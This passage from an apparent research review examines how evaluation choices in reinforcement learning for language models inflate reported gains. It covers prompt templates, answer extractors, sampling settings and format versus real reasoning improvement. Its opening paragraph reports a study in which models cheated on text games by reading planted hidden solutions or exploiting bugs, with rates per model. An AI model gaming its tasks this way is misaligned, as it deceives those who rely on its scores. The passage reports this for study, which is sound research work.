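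A single rate for both kinds of cheating doesn't separate forged results from answers found elsewhere, and the two can vary independently. In *Hack-Verifiable Environments*, Roth, Samanta and colleagues (2026) planted hidden solutions in some text-based games and exploitable bugs in others, then measured each kind of hack separately. GPT-5.4 never read a hidden solution but exploited a bug in 28% of trials. Grok 4.1 Fast read the solution in 56.3% of trials and exploited a bug in 32%. Across 12 models, the average was 12.7% for hidden solutions and 34.8% for bugs. These rates may not carry over from games to coding tasks.

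## Published gains measured again from a fairer baseline

In the code experiments, models raised their scores with programs that did not work. A published gain in mathematics can also be too large because the experimenters measured too low a score for the base model. If that model scores 49% in their setup but could score 64% in a better one, the reported gain includes 15 points that needed no training.

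Several evaluation choices can lower the baseline score. The prompt template may not suit the model, or the prompt may lack a solved example that shows the expected format. The extractor may miss correct answers, and the sampling settings may lead the model to repeat itself until it runs out of tokens. In an extreme case from *Procedural-skill SFT across capacity tiers* (2026), Qwen3.5-4B scored 0 out of 200 before fine-tuning, although spot checks found correct reasoning. On 167 of the tasks, the extractor required a final line beginning "ANSWER:", which the model often left out. This requirement does not explain the zero on the other 33 tasks.

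Let B and T be the published scores of the base model and the trained model. Let B* and T* be the scores they would get with a suitable prompt, extractor and sampling settings. Then

$$T - B = (T^* - B^*) + (B^* - B) - (T^* - T)$$

The first term on the right is the fair gain. The others are the points that the base model and the trained model lost to poor measurement. If both models lost 15 points, the published gain would still be right. The published gain is too large only if the base model lost more than the trained model, which is likely when training uses the same template and extractor as testing.

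### The same untrained model from 0% to 75%

*Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how the prompt template changes the scores of the Qwen2.5-Math base models. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (Hochlehnert, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2025) measured the same models after tuning each model's sampling settings. The table lists MATH-500 scores for Qwen2.5-Math-7B before RL training, taken from these two papers and from other teams.

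| Setup | Score | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1's template | 0.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| Qwen's default system prompt | 49.4% | *Spurious Rewards* |
| Qwen's template | 50.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Four solved examples | 61.6% | Liu and colleagues |
| Sampling at a temperature of 0.6 | 61.7% | Xin and colleagues |
| Tuned sampling settings | 64.3% | Hochlehnert and colleagues |
| Meaningless placeholder text around the question | 68.8% | *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts* |
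| The question alone | 69.0% | Liu and colleagues |
| One solved example, selected with the help of training | 75.4% | Wang and colleagues |

Sampling probably explains much of the difference between 49.4% and 64.3%. In Xin and colleagues' tests, this model scored 11 points lower when it always chose the most likely token, which can leave a model stuck in a loop.

The model does best without a template, and Liu and colleagues suspect that Qwen's developers pretrained it on questions followed directly by their answers. They also trained the 1.5B version with three prompt formats. Before training, it averaged 7.9% on five benchmarks with DeepSeek-R1's template, 24.2% with Qwen's and 33.1% with none. With a suitable set of training problems, all three runs reached about 40%. The gain was therefore about 32, 16 or 7 points depending on the format, although all three runs started from the same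 model. Liu and colleagues conclude that an unsuitable template destroys ability that reinforcement learning then rebuilds.

Adding solved examples to the prompt does not always make a baseline fairer. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Qwen's four official examples raised the 7B model's score on MATH-500 from 51.0% to 59.2% but lowered its score on AMC 2023 from 35.3% to 20.9%. For the 1.5B model, the first example alone slightly lowered the MATH-500 score.

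### Seven papers with disputed baselines

Chandak, Goel and Prabhu examined seven widely shared papers in *Incorrect Baseline Evaluations Call into Question Recent LLM-RL Claims* (May 2025). They compared the papers' starting scores with Qwen's official scores or with those of Hochlehnert and colleagues, a team that included Prabhu. They concluded that the true size of the improvement is unclear in most of the papers, and that quite a few trained models scored below a properly measured base model.

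The seven papers include *Spurious Rewards* and the one-problem study by Wang and colleagues. Three others, RENT, Intuitor and a paper on entropy minimisation, train a model to be more confident. The sixth rewards agreement among the model's own answers, and the seventh, VeriFree, trains the model to assign a higher probability to the reference answer.

*Do Recent LLM‑RL Papers Overstate Their Gains?*, a summary by Baobao Algorithm Notes, lists the fault alleged in each paper. RENT's base model had failed to follow the requested answer format on GSM8K, and it scored higher than the trained model when a boxed format was used. Intuitor's trained model did not beat its base model's official score, which was measured with solved examples in the prompt. The complaints about VeriFree and entropy minimisation concern sampling temperatures at or near zero. The paper on agreement reported starting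 scores below those measured elsewhere.

Some of these complaints are too broad. The summary alleges that Wang and colleagues set an unreasonable temperature such as 0.1 and evaluated the base and trained models differently, but they describe a single procedure, with a temperature of 0 for three benchmarks and 0.6 for the others. RENT's bad baseline on GSM8K does not discredit all of its results, because its MATH-500 scores before training, given earlier, are within a point of Hochlehnert and colleagues' for three of the four models that both teams tested.

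The next table shows MATH-500 results for two of the disputed papers. The first three rows are for Qwen2.5-Math-7B from *Spurious Rewards*, and the last two are for Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B from Wang and colleagues.

| Training reward | Published base | After training | Published gain | Re-measured base | Gain from re-measured base |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, correct answers | 49.4% | 78.5% | 29.1 | 64.3% | 14.2 |
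| 7B, random | 49.4% | 70.8% | 21.4 | 64.3% | 6.5 |
| 7B, format | 49.4% | 63.2% | 13.8 | 64.3% | −1.1 |
| 1.5B, correct answers to one problem | 36.0% | 73.6% | 37.6 | 51.7% | 21.9 |
| 1.5B, format | 36.0% | 65.0% | 29.0 | 51.7% | 13.3 |

The higher baseline halves the 7B model's gain from correct rewards and removes its gain from format rewards, at least at the final step. For the 1.5B model, format's share of the gain falls from 77% to 61%. The 51.7% is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 5.5 points over three runs.

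This calculation corrects the base model's score but keeps the trained model's published score, so it assumes that T* equals T. Some evidence supports this assumption for correct rewards. Hochlehnert and colleagues measured three models that other teams had trained from the same 7B base and found scores between 76.5% and 79.4%, close to the 78.5% in *Spurious Rewards*. That check does not cover models trained with random or format rewards.

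Chandak and colleagues acknowledge that comparing a trained model without examples to a base model with them is not fully fair, but argue that a method said to improve reasoning should still beat a prompt that requires no training. The one-problem study comes close to failing this test. With the training problem and a solution in its prompt, the untrained 7B model scored 75.4% on MATH-500, compared with 79.2% after training on that problem. The untrained model did better on three of the other five benchmarks, although its average was lower (37.4% against 40.2%). However, choosing this prompt did require training, because Wang and colleagues had picked the problem using results from an earlier training run on 1,209 problems.

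The Spurious Rewards team's June 2025 follow-up, *Spurious Rewards and Spurious Prompts*, acknowledges that different prompts make absolute scores hard to compare across papers, but reports that the findings hold with several prompts. The 2026 conference version of the original paper leaves the gains for random and correct rewards unchanged. Wang and colleagues attribute much of their gain to format correction, but argue that the rest exceeds what a format reward or an example in the prompt can produce.

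Chandak and colleagues ask researchers to release their trained models and individual outputs. Anyone could then measure both models in the same way, which would settle the dispute more directly than combining scores from different papers.

### Which gains survived

Hochlehnert and colleagues first measured how much scores change when the model stays the same. They tested nine models on AIME 2024, AMC 2023 and MATH-500. Changing only the random seed moved scores by up to 15 points on AIME 2024 and 13 on AMC 2023. Changing the temperature moved them by up to 15 points. Changing top_p, which controls how many unlikely tokens the sampler may choose, moved them by up to 8. The same model's AIME 2024 score differed by up to 8 points between computer clusters. One model scored 22.2% with one evaluation program and 17.7% with another.

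These swings are large partly because the tests are small. One more right answer on AIME 2024 adds 3.3 points. Hochlehnert and colleagues recommend averaging at least ten runs on tests this small. They also found that short token limits lowered scores and that instruction-tuned models did worse without their chat templates.

They then tested published models with the same evaluation program, using suitable templates and sampling settings tuned to each model. The table gives some of the scores before and after reinforcement learning.

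| Starting model | Trained model | MATH-500 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | Oat-Zero | 64.3% → 79.4% | 20.7% → 28.0% | 8.7% → 8.8% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | SimpleRL-Zoo | 64.3% → 76.9% | 20.7% → 22.7% | 8.7% → 10.7% |
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Oat-Zero | 51.7% → 73.5% | 11.3% → 16.0% | 5.7% → 6.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | Open Reasoner Zero | 64.6% → 83.9% | 3.3% → 19.7% | 0.0% → 15.7% |
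| R1-Distill-1.5B | Open-RS3 | 84.9% → 84.2% | 28.7% → 29.7% | 22.3% → 24.7% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B | DeepScaleR | 84.9% → 87.8% | 28.7% → 37.0% | 22.3% → 30.3% |

These base models gained 12 to 22 points on MATH-500 from reinforcement learning, though the paper's abstract describes the improvements as modest. That description better fits R1-Distill, which had already learned from DeepSeek-R1's written solutions. Most further reinforcement learning did not improve it significantly. Hochlehnert and colleagues could not reproduce the gains of 10 to 15 points reported for Open-RS on several benchmarks. DeepScaleR was the exception, with significant gains across benchmarks.

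The Qwen2.5-Math models barely improved on AIME 2025, and Hochlehnert and colleagues interpret this as a sign of overfitting to older tests. But the test has 30 problems, and scores varied between runs with standard deviations of about 2 to 4 points, so small real gains are still possible.

Even a standardised evaluation can understate a base model's ability. In the same tests, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-1.5B scored 3.3% on MATH-500. Wang and colleagues measured 3.2% for the same model, and 43.6% after training it on one problem. The model more likely had trouble with the test format than learned that much mathematics from one problem.

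Trained models' scores also change when they are measured again. Tu, Xuan and colleagues (2025), in *The Hidden Costs and Measurement Gaps of Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, retested an NVIDIA reasoning model with 32 single attempts per problem. Its Minerva score fell from the published 48.0% to 39.3%, but its AMC 2023 score rose from 79.3% to 85.7%.

### When a misread model selects the problems

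Mismeasuring the base model's ability can also affect which problems it trains on, because developers often choose problems by how often the model already solves them. In *Hints, Critics, and Teachers*, Fu (2026) wanted to compare training methods on problems so hard that GRPO gets almost no signal. Qwen2-VL-2B, a small model that reads images and text, answered 52,964 visual math problems eight times each. It scored 3.5% under the training reward, which required the form "Answer: X", and 43.4% when Fu rescored the same outputs for meaning.

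Fu used the second reading and kept the 21,630 problems, or 41%, that the model solved no more than once in eight attempts. Under the strict reading, the model's 3.5% score gives an average of 0.28 rewards per problem over eight attempts, so at most 14% of the problems can have two or more. At least 86% would have counted as hard, including about 24,000 that the model had solved at least twice.

A policy trained on that larger set could earn many new rewards just by learning to write "Answer:". The experimenter would see reward rise steeply on supposedly hard problems and might credit the training method with teaching new mathematics. Methods designed for problems with almost no right answers would also have shown little advantage, because the model was already producing right answers that went unrewarded.

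Fu later found the opposite error, in which the test extractor underrated trained models. One trained model wrote answers such as "Final answer: A. 5.", and the extractor rejected all 141 multiple-choice responses of this kind. The extractor also scored models trained to imitate a larger model 19 to 30 points too low. Correcting only the base model's score would have made these comparisons worse. Fu instead had a language model judge every full response, with no indication of which method had produced it.

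*Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes a similar reversal. All 12 fine-tuned versions of a model seemed to do worse than the base model on commonsense questions, by 3.0 points overall. When the team asked the same 300 questions again but requested only a letter, the fine-tuned models scored 1.7 points above the base model, and the team withdrew its finding. But on logic questions, the letter-only prompt reduced the base model's score to 29.6%, below the 33% expected from guessing.

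### Training every model before the test

Wang and Heckel (2026), in *Test-time RL alignment exposes task familiarity artifacts in LLM benchmarks*, try to remove the base model's disadvantage by training every model briefly before testing it. Each model first trains with GRPO on one problem with a known answer, which introduces the task and its format. It then trains on the test questions without their answers. The model writes 32 responses to each question, and those that give the most common answer among them receive the reward.

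In published scores, models fine-tuned from Qwen2.5-Math-7B outscored the base model by an average of 27.07 points. After the extra training, the gap almost disappeared, and the base model beat several of the fine-tuned ones. A Llama-based model shows the same pattern on MATH-500. Its published scores were 0.6% before reinforcement learning and 50.0% after, a gap of 49.4 points. With the extra training, the scores were 40.5% and 46.3%, a gap of 5.8 points.

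Part of the 27-point gap came from uneven measurement. Liu and colleagues reported the Qwen base model's score, while most of the fine-tuned models' scores came from the papers that introduced those models. But the extra training accounted for more of the gap than measurement did. Hochlehnert and colleagues still found that models trained from the same base led it by 12 to 15 points on MATH-500.

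The extra training may have closed the rest of the gap by making the base model better at mathematics. Its first stage resembles Wang and colleagues' training on one problem, and its second resembles the majority-vote reward in *Spurious Rewards*. Each of those methods raised MATH-500 scores about as much as ordinary training on correct answers. Equal final scores could therefore mean that the base model had the same ability all along, or that it caught up through the same kind of training.

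Wang and Heckel address a narrower concern, that the models overfit to the test questions. They trained models on half of MATH-500 and tested them on the other half, and the scores on the two halves were nearly the same. This suggests that the models did not just memorise answers, but a general improvement in mathematics would also produce similar scores on both halves.

R1-Distill kept its lead, which is the best evidence that the procedure does not erase every difference. An experiment that tested the stages separately makes it less likely that format explains the whole effect. For Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on MATH-500, majority voting alone helped more than training on the single problem, the stage meant to teach the format. Majority voting can teach a model to finish its answers, but it can also reinforce better ways of solving problems.

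Majority voting can also reward a model for always giving the same answer, because that answer always matches the model's own majority and earns the full reward. On a clinical test, Qwen2.5-1.5B trained without the first stage diagnosed appendicitis in 99.93% of its responses and was right 25.0% of the time.

The study gives good evidence that many fine-tuning recipes add little beyond a short, low-compute round of training. It does not establish how much of the original gap came from format. To measure that, an experimenter would have to adapt the base model without rewarding better answers, or change only how answers are extracted from a fixed set of responses.

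### Why pass@k answers a different question

Some comparisons give each model k attempts at every problem and count the problem as solved if any attempt is right. This measure, pass@k, estimates whether a right answer is within the model's reach. Pass@1 measures how reliably a single response is right. If a model solves a problem with probability c on each attempt, its chance of at least one success is

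$$1-(1-c)^k$$

Suppose a model reaches the right answer to Katy's problem in half of its responses but boxes only half of those. A box-only extractor accepts 25% of its responses and has a 99% chance of accepting at least one of 16 attempts. If training teaches the model to box every answer, pass@1 doubles to 50% and pass@16 hardly changes. The same would happen if the model had always boxed its answers and training had improved its arithmetic, raising the share of correct answers from 25% to 50%. A small difference in pass@k at high k is therefore consistent with a gain in either format or reliability.

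A fair comparison also gives both models the same number of attempts. Tu and colleagues criticise papers that report pass@k for the trained model but allow the base model fewer attempts, because the extra attempts alone can raise the trained model's score above the base model's.

Hochlehnert and colleagues found that when both models had the same number of attempts, DeepScaleR's lead over R1-Distill on AIME 2024 shrank from 9.0 points with one attempt to 0.6 with five and 0.2 with ten. R1-Distill could already reach most of the answers that DeepScaleR reached, but less reliably. s1.1-7B, which learned from written solutions, increased its lead over its starting model from 5.7 points with one attempt to 13.5 with ten, so it solved problems that the starting model rarely solved even with repeated attempts.

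## One set of outputs scored by two readers

Changing the prompt or sampling settings can give a base model a fairer baseline, but it also changes what the model writes. To isolate the effect of measurement, an experimenter can score the same responses with two different readers.

### Format gain and format share

Lyu turned this into a measure of how much of a reported gain is format. Let h be an extractor copied from public code. Let ω be a second extractor that counts a stated answer in the same way for both models, whether it is in a box or in plain text. Each extractor gives its own figure for the improvement from the base model to the trained model:

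$$g_{\text{rep}} = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, h) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, h)$$

$$g_{\text{fix}} = \text{acc}(\text{trained}, \omega) - \text{acc}(\text{base}, \omega)$$

The format gain is D = g_rep − g_fix, and the format share is D divided by g_rep.

The question about a runner's average speed, which only the trained model answered in a box, comes from ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions. Lyu gave 500 of these questions to Qwen2.5-7B and to a SimpleRL-Zoo model that another team had trained from it by reinforcement learning. The trained model scored 30.6 points higher than Qwen2.5-7B with an extractor that reads only the box, but 9.8 points higher when Lyu's fixed extractor was used on the same outputs. The format gain is therefore 20.8 points, and the format share is 68%.

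Other extractors gave very different results on these outputs:

| Extractor | Where it looks | Gain in points |
|---|---|---|
| MATH evaluation code, Open-Reasoner-Zero | The last box | +30.6 |
| Lyu's fixed extractor | The box, then answers stated in the text | +9.8 |
| Qwen2.5-Math | The box, then letters in the text | +1.0 |
| OpenAI's simple-evals | A line reading "Answer: X" | −1.8 |

The prompt had not asked for an "Answer:" line, which explains the last row. The third row points to a weakness in the fixed extractor, which failed to find an answer in 56 of the base model's outputs but only 7 of the trained model's. In 43 of those 56, Qwen2.5-Math's extractor found the right answer, usually because the base model had written out the chosen option on a line of its own. Lyu accepts that 9.8 points overstates how much the answers improved here. Language models that read a sample of 80 responses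 from each model judged both 90.0% accurate, so the true format share may be well above 68%.

### Four pairs of 7B models

Lyu tested seven pairs of released models in which the second was trained directly from the first with verifiable rewards. Every model answered up to 500 questions from each of eight benchmarks under two prompts, one that asked for a boxed answer and one that made no format request of its own.

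The main result concerns multiple-choice questions outside mathematics, from ARC-Challenge and two tests of general knowledge, MMLU and MMLU-Pro. Lyu kept only cases where the first extractor reported a clear gain and the fixed extractor could read at least half of each model's outputs, at similar rates for both models. That left 46 comparisons from four pairs of 7B models. Three pairs used Qwen models and the fourth used Mistral-7B. The Qwen pairs accounted for 98.5% of the total gain.

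The average gain was 22.5 points as reported with the public extractors and 4.0 points with the fixed extractor. The pooled format share, the sum of the format gains divided by the sum of the reported gains, was 82% (95% interval 77% to 87%). It was between 81% and 84% on each of the three benchmarks.

Among outputs that the fixed extractor could read, 66.9% of the trained models' contained a box, compared with 29.5% of the base models'. Most of the base models' other answers followed a phrase such as "the answer is". The format share was only slightly lower with the prompt that asked for a box (79%) than with the other prompt (86%), because the trained models still used the box more often.

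Lyu wrote the fixed extractor, so its rules might have produced the result. As a check, two Claude models read 2,720 of the responses without being given the answer key or told which model wrote each one, and a third resolved the cases where they differed. Scored this way, the format share was 77% (95% interval 70% to 85%). The Claude models' readings matched the fixed extractor's on 98.6% of the responses where it found an answer. They also found answers in many responses where it found none, and those answers were more often right when they came from the trained models. Lyu's sample was too small to tell whether 77% and 82% differ, and no person has read the responses.

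The choice of public extractor had a larger effect. The format share was 85% and 83% for the two extractors that read only the box, but 56% for Qwen2.5-Math's. Across all 112 combinations of model pair, benchmark and prompt, the highest and lowest reported gains differed by a median of 15 points. Lyu chose to apply the box-only extractors to these benchmarks, though the extractors' developers do not. The 82% is therefore the result of using such an extractor on general multiple-choice questions, not an estimate of how much published results are inflated.

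### Where the format share is small

The result did not hold for the larger Qwen2.5-32B and a model trained from it with DAPO, another RLVR recipe. Their format share was 2.1%, with a 95% interval from −18.5% to 19.9%. Before generating any outputs, Lyu had declared that a share below 40% would limit the finding to models of 7 billion parameters or fewer.

The 32B base and trained models also did not differ in the way that creates a format gain. The base model used a box in 99.2% of its outputs when the prompt asked for one, and even the trained model did so in only 14.8% when the prompt did not ask. This pair differs from the others in size, training recipe and developer, so we cannot tell from it which of these matters.

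Free-form math gave a similar result. On GSM8K and MATH-500, both the base and the trained models boxed 96% to 97% of the answers that the fixed extractor could extract. The two box-only extractors therefore gave nearly the same gains as the fixed one, with a format share of 1.3%. Some other extractors gave smaller gains than the fixed one, so a poor extractor can hide real improvement as well as show false improvement. Over seven comparisons, verl's flexible rule, which takes the last number in the response, gave a total gain of 50.8 points, compared with 69.4 for the fixed extractor.

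Two pilots exposed problems with the fixed extractor itself:

- **No stated answer.** With a different system message, the format share for one Qwen2.5-Math-7B pair on MMLU was 31%, compared with 88% and 86% under the main prompts. The base model gave no readable answer in 45.2% of its outputs, and the trained model in 24.2%. Where the extractor did find an answer, the two models were about equally accurate, at 55.8% and 56.7%. Most of the supposed gain in answers came from stating an answer at all.
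- **Answers in unexpected places.** For a Llama-3.1-8B pair, the fixed extractor reported a loss of 19 points because the trained model more often put its answers where the extractor did not look. Among outputs it could read, accuracy was 73.8% for the base model and 75.5% for the trained one.

The first pilot shows that g_fix includes any gain from learning to finish a response. Counting that gain as format, rather than as part of solving the problem, would raise the format share above Lyu's figure.

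Lyu also did not measure how much of any published gain came from format. SimpleRL-Zoo reports that training raised Qwen2.5-Math-7B's MMLU score by 18.6 points, from 38.0% to 56.6%, but it used its own prompt and sampling settings. On Lyu's outputs for the same two models, with the prompt that asked for a box, the gain was 31.8 points with a box-only extractor and 3.8 with the fixed one, while Qwen2.5-Math's extractor gave a loss of 12.2 points. Finding how much of the published 18.6 points came from format would require outputs generated with SimpleRL-Zoo's settings. Lyu surveyed 18 model releases and found that 13 of their 17 sets of results on such benchmarks came from answers extracted from text, so published gains could contain a format gain of unknown size.

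### Splitting a strict gain

Chang and colleagues made the same kind of split on models they had trained themselves, which let them change the rewarded format and observe the effect. Their strict reader takes the first number after `####`. Their lenient reader takes the same number if there is one and otherwise falls back on the last number in the response. Let γ be lenient accuracy minus strict accuracy, measured before training (γ₀) and after (γ_RL). The change in strict accuracy is then

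$$\Delta_{\text{strict}} = (\gamma_0 - \gamma_{\text{RL}}) + \Delta_{\text{lenient}}$$

The term in brackets is how much training narrows the gap between the two readers. It equals Lyu's format gain if h is the strict reader and ω the lenient one. The table gives results on GSM8K after 100 training steps and the format share calculated from them. SmolLM2 is a small open model from Hugging Face.

| Model and prompt | Strict accuracy | Gap closed | Lenient gain | Format share |
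|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, default | 11.1% → 75.4% | 59.7 | 4.6 | 93% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, reworded request | 54.4% → 74.5% | 16.1 | 3.9 | 80% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B, one worked example | 55.5% → 72.3% | 13.1 | 3.6 | 78% |
| SmolLM2-1.7B, default | 10.2% → 41.5% | 26.2 | 5.2 | 84% |
| OLMo-2-7B, default | 65.6% → 85.4% | 15.8 | 4.1 | 79% |
| Qwen2.5-7B, default | 77.7% → 91.6% | 14.1 | −0.2 | 102% |

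The first three rows use the same two models. Rewording the request cut the gain under strict scoring from 64 points to 20 but left the gain under lenient scoring at about 4, so most of the 64-point gain depended on how poorly the untrained model followed the original request.

The lenient reader accepts every right answer that the strict one accepts, so γ cannot fall below zero. The format gain therefore cannot exceed the gap before training, and training closed nearly all of that gap in most of these runs. An experimenter could estimate the format gain quite well before training by scoring the base model's outputs with both readers.

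The result was more extreme on an easier test of 500 new arithmetic problems. Strict accuracy for Qwen2.5-1.5B rose from 11.4% before training to 98.4% after, while Math-Verify scored the same responses at 98.0% before and 98.4% after. Before training, the model could already do almost all of the arithmetic but rarely wrote the answer after the hash signs.

Chang and colleagues also changed the answer convention. Qwen2.5-1.5B gained about 69 points when they used `####` for both training and testing, and about 7 points when they used the box for both. It finished at about 76% in both cases, but it started much higher with the box because the untrained model already boxed most of its answers when asked. SmolLM2, which followed neither convention well at first, gained about 30 points with each.

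Another control rewarded right answers wherever they appeared. This reduced Qwen2.5-1.5B's average gain under the strict reader from 62.7 points to 7.3. The three runs ranged from a loss of 10.4 points to a gain of 21.9, so the model sometimes adopted the marker even without a reward for it.

### What people found in the same responses

The lenient reader can also be wrong, so Chang and colleagues had two people judge 625 responses. The annotators recorded each response's final answer without seeing the answer key. They marked the answers as correct or incorrect only after the team had locked those records. A third person settled disagreements.

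| Setting | Strict gain | Gain by human judgement | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B on GSM8K | 64.3 | 2.1 to 4.8 | −27.2 to +30.4 |
| SmolLM2-1.7B on GSM8K | 31.3 | 2.4 to 9.8 | −20.1 to +24.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B on MATH-500 | 8.5 | −9.7 to −6.6 | −33.4 to +6.3 |

The third column is a range because the annotators left some responses unresolved. The last column adds the uncertainty from judging only a sample, and its intervals are very wide. The strict gain was larger than the gain in right answers in all three settings, by at least 33.9 points for Qwen2.5-1.5B. All three intervals include zero, so the data do not show whether the models got better or worse at giving right answers.

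The negative estimate in the last row plausibly comes from the model's training on GSM8K, where the answers are whole numbers, with a reward for a number after `####`. The team then asked for the same format on MATH-500, where many answers are fractions, negative numbers or expressions. In one of the three runs, the model correctly worked out −50 and boxed it, then wrote `#### 50`. On another problem it boxed 6 + 9i and wrote `#### 69`.

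In that run, 67 of the 500 responses had the right value in a box and a wrong one after the hash signs. On the 320 problems whose answers were non-negative integers, the number of correct answers after the hash signs rose from 178 to 246. On the other 180, it fell from 87 to 13. The model had learned to put a non-negative integer after the marker even when its work had led to something else.

Under this request, Math-Verify scores fell by 6.8 to 11.0 points in all three runs, while the strict reader's scores rose by 11.0 and 15.8 points in two of them. When the prompt asked for a box instead, Math-Verify scores changed by less than 2 points. The models had apparently kept their mathematical ability, but the learned format damaged the answers they reported. Training can therefore improve a model's format while reducing the number of correct final answers.

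### Training on one format and asking for another

In the five runs that trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on boxed answers, training usually weakened the model's compliance with a request for `####`. These runs were half of a crossed design. With each random seed, Chang and colleagues also trained a second copy with a reward for `####`, then tested both copies with requests for each format. Comparing all the copies with the same untrained model separates the effects of training from what the model already did.

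When asked to put its answer after `####`, the untrained model did so in 95.5% of its responses. The table shows how often the model did this after each kind of training, counting both right and wrong answers.

| Seed | After boxed training | After `####` training |
|---|---|---|
| 83 | 60.1% | 99.7% |
| 84 | 25.6% | 99.8% |
| 85 | 98.0% | 99.7% |
| 86 | 59.5% | 99.9% |
| 87 | 21.1% | 99.9% |

Compliance with the `####` request fell in every boxed run except seed 85. In the four runs where it fell, 3,071 of the 3,082 responses without the requested answer contained a boxed answer instead. Two rewordings of the request gave the same pattern across the seeds.

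The loss occurred in only one direction. When the prompt asked for a box, every trained model used one at least 99.5% of the time, including those trained on `####`. This is probably because Qwen2.5 already tended strongly to box its answers, and the boxed reward strengthened that tendency.

On GSM8K, matching the training format to the requested format mostly affected where the answer appeared. It raised scores by an average of 42.7 points under the strict reader and lowered them by 0.2 under Math-Verify. Without the match, a person reading the response would lose little, but a program that extracts the answer from after the hash signs would often find none.

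A model can easily acquire such a preference through fine-tuning. Chang and colleagues fine-tuned two copies of Qwen2.5-1.5B on the same 7,377 solutions, changing only the final marker, `####` for one copy and a box for the other. Before fine-tuning, the model scored 55.9 points lower when asked for `####` than when asked for a boxed answer, with a strict reader for each format. After fine-tuning on `####`, it scored 53.5 points higher with `####`. The gap barely changed in the copy fine-tuned on boxed answers. Accuracy under a lenient reader fell from 70% to about 55% in both copies, so a model can learn a format while getting worse at the problems.

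Training a model on one format does not always reduce its compliance with requests for another. Before this training, OLMo-2-7B followed requests for JSON and XML more than 97% of the time. Training it on either format did not reduce its compliance with requests for the other in any of three runs.

### Formatting features inside the model

Readers can only compare finished text, so Du, Tang and colleagues (2026), in *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?*, looked for the same distinction in a model's internal activations. They used a sparse autoencoder, a small network that represents each activation as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary. Many of these features match something recognisable, such as a line break. They trained one autoencoder on activations from both the base model and its later checkpoints, so each feature kept the same meaning throughout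 training.

The main model was Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct, trained for 600 steps with a reward for a correct answer in a box or answer tags. Only about ten features changed much, mostly close to the model's output. The features that grew were active on arithmetic operators, the edges of LaTeX formulas, paragraph breaks and the starts of new steps. Features for the people, objects and units in a problem weakened, as did those for connecting text. About 86% of the total growth came in the first 50 steps.

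Du and colleagues describe the features that grew as formatting features. That fits the ones for paragraph breaks and LaTeX markers, but the feature that grew most was active on arithmetic operators. A model that writes more operators may be showing more of its calculation, which could affect the answer as well as the layout.

To test whether these features cause the change in scores, the team added the features to the base model's activations as it generated text, without any training. This technique is called steering.

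| Model | Strict accuracy | Lenient accuracy | Answers in the required format |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 5.0% | 27.5% | 9.2% |
| Base model with steering | 19.2% | 33.3% | 60.0% |
| After reinforcement learning | 17.5% | 30.8% | 53.3% |

Steering reproduced the trained model's scores at only one strength, and strict accuracy fell to zero at twice that strength. Random directions did not show the same peak. The sample was small, and the 95% interval for the steered model's strict accuracy runs from 13% to 27%. According to the paper's abstract, steering recovers around 80% of the gain from training, but in this table its effect is slightly larger than that of training.

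This is good evidence that a few features are enough to produce the change in format. It is weaker evidence that nothing else changed, because steering adds the same vector at every step and cannot reproduce a change that depends on the calculation in progress. Du and colleagues found signs of such a change. Removing a separate set of features linked to arithmetic from the trained model lowered its lenient accuracy on GSM8K from 35.8% to 24.2%, while removing a set of formatting features changed it by less than one percentage point. Forcing the arithmetic features on in the base model recovered only about 6 of the 34 points that reinforcement learning had added in that test.

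### Does a short run mostly teach format?

Du and colleagues conclude that short reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model to lay out and mark answers it can already find. The 93% format share for Qwen2.5-1.5B and the steering results support this, but several other results limit how far the conclusion applies.

In the first case, the model already uses the format. Chang and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-1.5B on MATH with boxed answers, which it used in 89.4% of its responses at the start. The strict and lenient readers differed by only 0.2 points, so better formatting could add almost nothing to the score. Strict accuracy on MATH-500 rose by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.0 points in three runs, and lenient accuracy by 2.2, 1.4 and 0.4. These short runs improved the model little by either measure. Lyu's 32B pair is a stronger counterexample, because its gains were clear and almost none came from format.

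Answers also improve slightly in many runs where format accounts for most of the gain. OLMo-2-7B gained 3.5 to 4.4 points under Math-Verify in three runs, and each 95% interval excluded zero. In Du and colleagues' own four GRPO runs tested on GSM8K, strict accuracy rose by 12 to 23 points and lenient accuracy by 5 to 10. The format share ranged from 43% to 78%, so in one run more than half of the gain came from better answers.

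Longer training can increase the gain in correct answers. Du and colleagues found that their first run had levelled off because the learning rate was falling, so they continued for 2,000 steps at a constant rate. Lenient accuracy reached 40.8%, up from the base model's 30.0% in the same test. Strict accuracy rose from 5.0% to 40.8%, as the model put almost every answer in the required format. The lenient gain was about three times that of the short run, but format's share of the strict gain fell only from about 74% to 70%, because the model also learned the format more fully.

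When Chang and colleagues extended a Qwen2.5-1.5B run from 100 steps to 300, the gain under lenient scoring similarly rose from 1.7 points to 5.2. Their main test measured a gain of 4.6 points for the same model after 100 steps, so part of this rise could be measurement noise.

Another comparison uses worked examples in the prompt, which can show a model the format without changing its weights. In Du and colleagues' tests, examples raised a base model's GSM8K score from 39.6% to 74.8%, close to the 76.0% that reinforcement learning achieved without examples. On the harder MATH-500, they raised it only from 36.0% to 45.2%, while reinforcement learning reached 61.4%. The examples could therefore replace the training only on GSM8K.

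None of these methods identifies which change in a model's behaviour improved its answers. *What RL Brings to Reasoning* (2026) compares Qwen3-4B-Base with a version trained by GRPO. On AIME problems, the trained model wrote "Wait" about 5.7 times per response, against 0.3 for the base model. The trained model also opened its responses in far fewer ways. The paper stresses that such differences do not show what caused the improvement, so it tests them by imposing the changes on the base model.

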